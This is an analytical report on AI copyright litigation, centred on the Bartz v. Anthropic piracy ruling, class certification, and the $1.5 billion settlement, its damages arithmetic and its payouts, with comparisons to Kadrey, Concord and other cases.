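The Third Circuit ruled against ROSS on 29 September 2026. The court emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but copyright lawyers expected others to test its reasoning almost immediately. The next month, the Copyright Alliance cited the decision in its OpenAI brief, where it also called OpenAI's reliance on *Bartz* and *Kadrey* "misplaced". Judges in New York and California do not have to follow the Third Circuit,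 and a case about a tool that competed directly with Westlaw is a poor guide to one about a general chatbot.

The US government backed the developers in the OpenAI litigation. It urged courts to consider training separately from what a model later shows the public, as Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains. Sag welcomed the government's rejection of market dilution and, like its brief, stressed that Chhabria's discussion of dilution was dicta. The trade groups in *Concord* similarly called that discussion an "advisory opinion". Alsup's remarks about piracy, which the plaintiffs in *Mosaic* rely on, were also dicta, so two of the passages most useful to copyright owners did not decide the cases they come from.

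*Concord* may test the part of Alsup's reasoning that depended on Claude's output. The *Bartz* plaintiffs did not allege that Claude's output infringed their work, but the lyrics Claude produces are a central issue in the music publishers' case. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, Judge Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that nine days later she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue.

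No fair use ruling had been reported in *Concord* by early December. In November a judge dismissed another lawsuit by music publishers, over more than 20,000 songs, but Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* notes that the publishers may amend their complaint. The judge in *Mosaic* has moved his summary judgment hearing to 18 December, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). The authors who lost to Meta have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, arguing that courts have already reached different answers, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. If he and the Ninth Circuit allow the appeal, the Ninth Circuit could settle his disagreement with Alsup about market harm.

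## How the piracy ruling led to a $1.5 billion settlement

Scholars argued about training, but the pirated books determined how much Anthropic would pay. The Copyright Alliance had thought the piracy holding might matter most, because most of the developers being sued had used the same shadow libraries. If other judges followed Alsup, which was far from certain, those developers could win on training and still owe enormous damages for the downloads.

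### Can training excuse the download?

Developers say that fair use depends on how they ultimately used a book, not how they got it. They cite a few cases in which courts held that a copier's bad faith does not directly affect fair use. Alsup answered that no court had ever held that pirating a book was necessary when the copier could have bought it.

In Bloomberg Law's *An Anthropic Deal Won't Jeopardize the Affordable AI Future* (2025), intellectual property lawyer Sarah Fink described a choice between judging each "individual act" and judging the "ultimate purpose", and said earlier cases support both approaches.

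In *Kadrey*, Chhabria came close to letting a later fair use excuse piracy. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, he treated Meta's downloads as a necessary and integral part of training its models, and he found the training fair. The facts were similar to those in *Bartz*. One Meta employee had called LibGen "essential" for matching the best models, and executives allegedly approved its use despite warnings about the legal risk. The Copyright Alliance was still confident that judges in the AI cases would not let a later fair use become a "backward facing shield" for piracy.

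The facts explain part of the difference. Anthropic kept books it had decided never to train on, so its whole library is harder to describe as a step in training. But Alsup's remarks about piracy imply that Meta's downloading was infringement too. Both approaches also have awkward consequences. Chhabria's approach gives developers little reason to pay for a book before training on it. Under Alsup's, a company could owe up to $150,000 for downloading a book when it could have bought a cheap used copy and trained on that.

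Plaintiffs noticed how useful Alsup's approach was. Edward Lee calls their response the "Shadow Library Strategy", in which they focus their claims on the downloads and try to avoid the dispute over training. Wolters Kluwer reports that most new lawsuits over books include allegations about shadow libraries.

### Class certification and the damages

On 17 July 2025 Alsup certified a class action over the piracy, which expanded the dispute from a few books to hundreds of thousands. The authors' lawyer Rachel Geman had called it "an open and shut case of largescale copyright infringement", according to Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement*. Anthropic's lawyer Douglas Winthrop replied that owners should sue individually, since statutory damages already make a single claim worth bringing. Alsup sided with the authors. His certification order compared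 the downloading to Napster, the music-sharing service, and said that proving it for the whole class would be "straightforward".

Anthropic had objected that identifying the books and their owners would be a nightmare, but its own records weakened that argument. Its catalogues of the pirated files listed ISBNs, the standard numbers for published books. Its engineers also used hashing, which converts a file into a short code so that a computer can find matching copies. They looked for duplicates because training on several copies of one book made a model memorise the text and perform less well.

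Alsup limited the class to books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, leaving out Books3. Each book needed an ISBN or an Amazon identification number, and a copyright registered within five years of publication and early enough for its owner to claim statutory damages. Both authors and publishers qualified. After the lawyers removed duplicates and applied these conditions, 482,460 works remained from the seven million copies.

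| Award per work | When it applies | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100 | The settlement, before fees and costs | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Most accounts put the possible damages at $360 million to $72 billion. The lower figure assumes that the authors would have won at trial and that the jury would not have found the infringement innocent.

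CCIA said that Anthropic's liability could reach $1 trillion, more than the GDP of Switzerland. Multiplying seven million copies by the maximum award of $150,000 gives about that amount, but this counts duplicate copies as separate works and includes books whose owners had not registered them in time to qualify for statutory damages. Using the confirmed number of works reduces the total by about 93%, even assuming the maximum award for every book. Nobody had a final list in early August, however, and Anthropic's own estimate of five million works also proved far too high.

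Wolters Kluwer calls the case "bet-the-company" litigation and says Anthropic settled because it could have owed more than it was worth. That is an exaggeration, because the maximum damages for the confirmed number of works were less than the $183 billion at which investors valued the company that September. But even a fifth of the maximum would have been more than the $13 billion Anthropic had just raised.

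### The campaign against the class

Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the certification before trial. In its brief, the company said that Alsup had "rushed" to certify the class without a reliable way to identify its members, Law360 reported. It also argued that a fair trial would have to examine the ownership, registration and validity of individual copyrights.

Several groups filed briefs supporting the request in August 2025. CCIA, TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and others warned that "bloated class actions" would discourage investment in AI. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, feared "a template for similar massive copyright classes" against other developers, according to MediaPost's *Silicon Valley, Digital Rights Groups Back Anthropic In Battle With Authors*. NetChoice also said courts had not settled whether the First Amendment protects the use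 of copyrighted works in generative AI.

EFF, Public Knowledge and their allies were more worried that the case would end before the courts answered important questions about authors' rights and AI. They called the class certification a "death knell" because tens of billions of dollars in possible damages would force Anthropic to settle.

The authors' reply was due on 14 August. Geman had already argued for them in the district court that Anthropic had taken the books from pirate sites instead of buying them and getting a licence to copy them. In Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed* (2025), Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild said she was "grateful but unsurprised", because the claims over the two libraries met all the requirements for a class action.

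Anthropic had a point about ownership. Alsup later acknowledged "some risk" that disputes over who owned the rights could undo the class. But these disputes were mostly between authors and publishers over who should get the money, and had little bearing on whether Anthropic had downloaded the books.

EFF and its allies were right about the pressure to settle. The two sides signed a preliminary agreement on 25 August, before the Ninth Circuit had decided whether to take the case.

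The industry kept campaigning, with other lawsuits in mind. In October, Chamber of Progress asked President Trump for an executive order telling the Justice and Commerce departments to oppose large plaintiff classes in AI copyright cases. According to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025), the group also wanted the departments to argue against "heavily compounded" statutory damages.

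### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest into a fund, with no right to take back unclaimed money. Each work would get an equal amount, about $3,000. For most books, the default was an even split between author and publisher, unless their contract provided otherwise. Textbooks had no default split because their contracts vary more.

Anthropic also had to destroy the files it took from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror and any copies of them, except those the law required it to preserve. It could keep its scans of purchased books. The settlement did not give Anthropic a licence for future training or require it to delete any models.

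In return, the class gave up its claims over Anthropic's past "inputs", which included training as well as piracy. Members kept any claims over what Claude produces, and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025. Owners of books not on the final list gave up no claims.

Anthropic also stated that the training data for its commercially released models included no part of the LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror datasets, but it did not mention Books3. Alsup had found that the company trained models on parts of both LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, so the statement can be true only if Anthropic had not released those models commercially.

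Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, saw the deal as a possible sign that Anthropic lacked confidence in its fair use defence. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Settlement Has Historic Implications* (2025), he linked the deal to a broader shift in the courts towards copyright owners. His reading of Anthropic's confidence is plausible for the pirated library, where Alsup had rejected the defence, but the settlement is much weaker evidence about training, where Anthropic had already won. The settlement was only about 2% of the maximum damages, so even a company that expected to win at trial might have paid it to avoid a small chance of a ruinous award.

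### Alsup's doubts and the first reactions

Alsup did not approve the deal at the first hearing, on 8 September. Fink recounted that Alsup warned that lawyers were negotiating behind the scenes and that the result would be "forced down the throat of authors". News reports collected in drwebdomain.blog's *Media Roundup & Statements* (2025) also describe his concern that authors would "get the shaft" if they did not hear about the claims process.

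Alsup sent the lawyers many questions, and their answers improved the deal for authors. Both sides accepted that every book on the settlement's list met the conditions for registration and downloading, so claimants had to prove only that they owned the rights. The authors' lawyers agreed to collect their fees at the same pace as class members were paid.

Alsup gave preliminary approval on 25 September. He explained in his *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) that the authors had "a strong case on the downloading" but could still lose everything at trial or on appeal. The payment was also four times the ordinary minimum of $750, which he said was the most common award in copyright cases.

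Publishers welcomed the settlement but did not accept the ruling that training was fair use. In *AAP Applauds Court's Preliminary Approval of Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Maria Pallante, president of the Association of American Publishers, called piracy "an astonishingly poor decision for a tech company" and an expensive one. She hoped other courts would find that unlicensed training was not fair use either.

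Keith Kupferschmid of the Copyright Alliance (2025) called the settlement "a thunderclap" for anyone using pirated works and said it proved that AI companies could afford to compensate copyright owners and continue to innovate. It showed that Anthropic could afford one very large payment. But the $3,000 per book settled a lawsuit over past conduct, so it is a poor guide to what a training licence would cost or whether a smaller developer could pay for one.

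British groups were pleased but more careful about what the deal had achieved. In *Transatlantic Comments on the Anthropic AI Settlement*, Dan Conway, head of the Publishers Association, told Anderson that the settlement was a "clear win" for owners with copyright registered in the United States. This matters for British authors because they have copyright without registering, but could join the class only if they had registered in time. Conway also called the outcome "fundamentally limited", because it covered only past use of pirated books and set no clear precedent for licensing. Anna Ganley of the Society of Authors said it was "just the start".

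Andrea Bartz declared victory in a *New York Times* essay. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Andrea Bartz declares victory, issues warning to AI companies in NYT* (2025) quotes her telling technology companies, "You are not above the law." She still rejected Alsup's view of training, saying she did not write novels so that an algorithm could "mimic my voice."

### Final approval and the payments

Some authors thought they should hold out for more. A company called ClaimsHero ran advertisements encouraging them to leave the settlement and sue separately, which Alsup called "a fraud of immense proportions". Soon after retiring at the end of 2025, he told a conference that damages "should be restricted to what harm has truly been caused", according to AI Humanist's *Hearing from Judge Alsup*. By that standard, $3,000 is generous for one pirated copy of a book. It seems small only compared with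 the $150,000 maximum, which is partly meant to punish.

Few owners opted out of the settlement. The court received 350 valid requests to do so, covering 1,802 works, and 54 objections or comments. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. She rejected objections that it was too small, as well as requests for a licensing scheme, the deletion of models and a trial. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), she wrote that these went beyond the settlement or ignored the risk of losing.

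She was tougher on the lawyers, awarding them $101,561,111, or about 6.8% of the fund. They had first asked for $300 million and then for $187.5 million, which was almost seven times the value of their time at their usual rates. She also cut the extra payments to the three lead plaintiffs from the requested $50,000 to $15,000 each.

In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said the company was pleased that "more than 91% of authors and publishers" had claimed their share. The court's figure is the share of works claimed, 440,490 of 482,460 (91.3%), rather than the share of authors and publishers. Sridhar also said Alsup's ruling that training on books is fair use "remains the law today", which overstates the reach of one trial judge's decision.

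Unclaimed books increased the payment for each claimed work. After legal fees and expected costs, about $1.38 billion remains, or roughly $3,100 per claimed work. The first payments, of $2,203.56 per work, were due to start in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The rest depends on Anthropic's final contribution, which it must make within 30 days of its stock market listing that month.

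Dividing the money has caused new arguments. In September, the *New York Times* reported that some authors were accusing their publishers of trying to deny them part of the payout (quoted in Stabenow, 2026, *#thiswritinglife*). Other authors got nothing because their publishers had failed to register their books. The Authors Guild says Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for this.

Charles Graeber was proud that "a ragtag bunch of authors" had stood up to Anthropic and got "a meaningful number" out of it. But he had turned down work during the case, and he said in NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, "I'm much poorer for this settlement, ironically." Bartz hoped the lawsuit would be "the first of many steps" towards fairer treatment, but said companies were still using the technology to try to put authors out of a job.

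### What each side gained from the lack of an appeal

The settlement ended the case before the Ninth Circuit could review the class certification, the piracy holding or the training ruling. Fink regretted that a higher court would not decide in the case whether to judge the download separately from the training.

Anthropic probably gained more from the settlement. It gave up the chance to overturn the piracy holding, but the amount it agreed to pay already reflected that chance. It also protected a favourable training ruling that the Authors Guild had been sure an appeals court would reverse. And it obtained a release from past training claims covering almost half a million books. Of those books' owners, the training ruling had bound only the three plaintiffs because, as the Authors Guild points out, Alsup certified the class only for piracy.

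By settling, the authors also avoided serious risks. The Ninth Circuit might have broken up the class, leaving most members with no realistic way to sue. It might also have agreed with Alsup that training was fair use, and that decision would have bound every federal trial judge in California and eight other western states. Under the settlement, class members can still sue if Anthropic copies their books for new models, and judges in those cases may follow Alsup's ruling but don't have to. But the authors lost a chance to establish that developers need permission to train, which many of them wanted more than the money.

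Wolters Kluwer concludes that "nobody really won", because authors got paid without gaining any control over future training and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion despite winning on fair use. That is too gloomy about Anthropic, which avoided a potentially ruinous trial by settling and kept the fair use ruling, which it needed most. But some authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement are still suing the company, and they kept all their claims over piracy and training.
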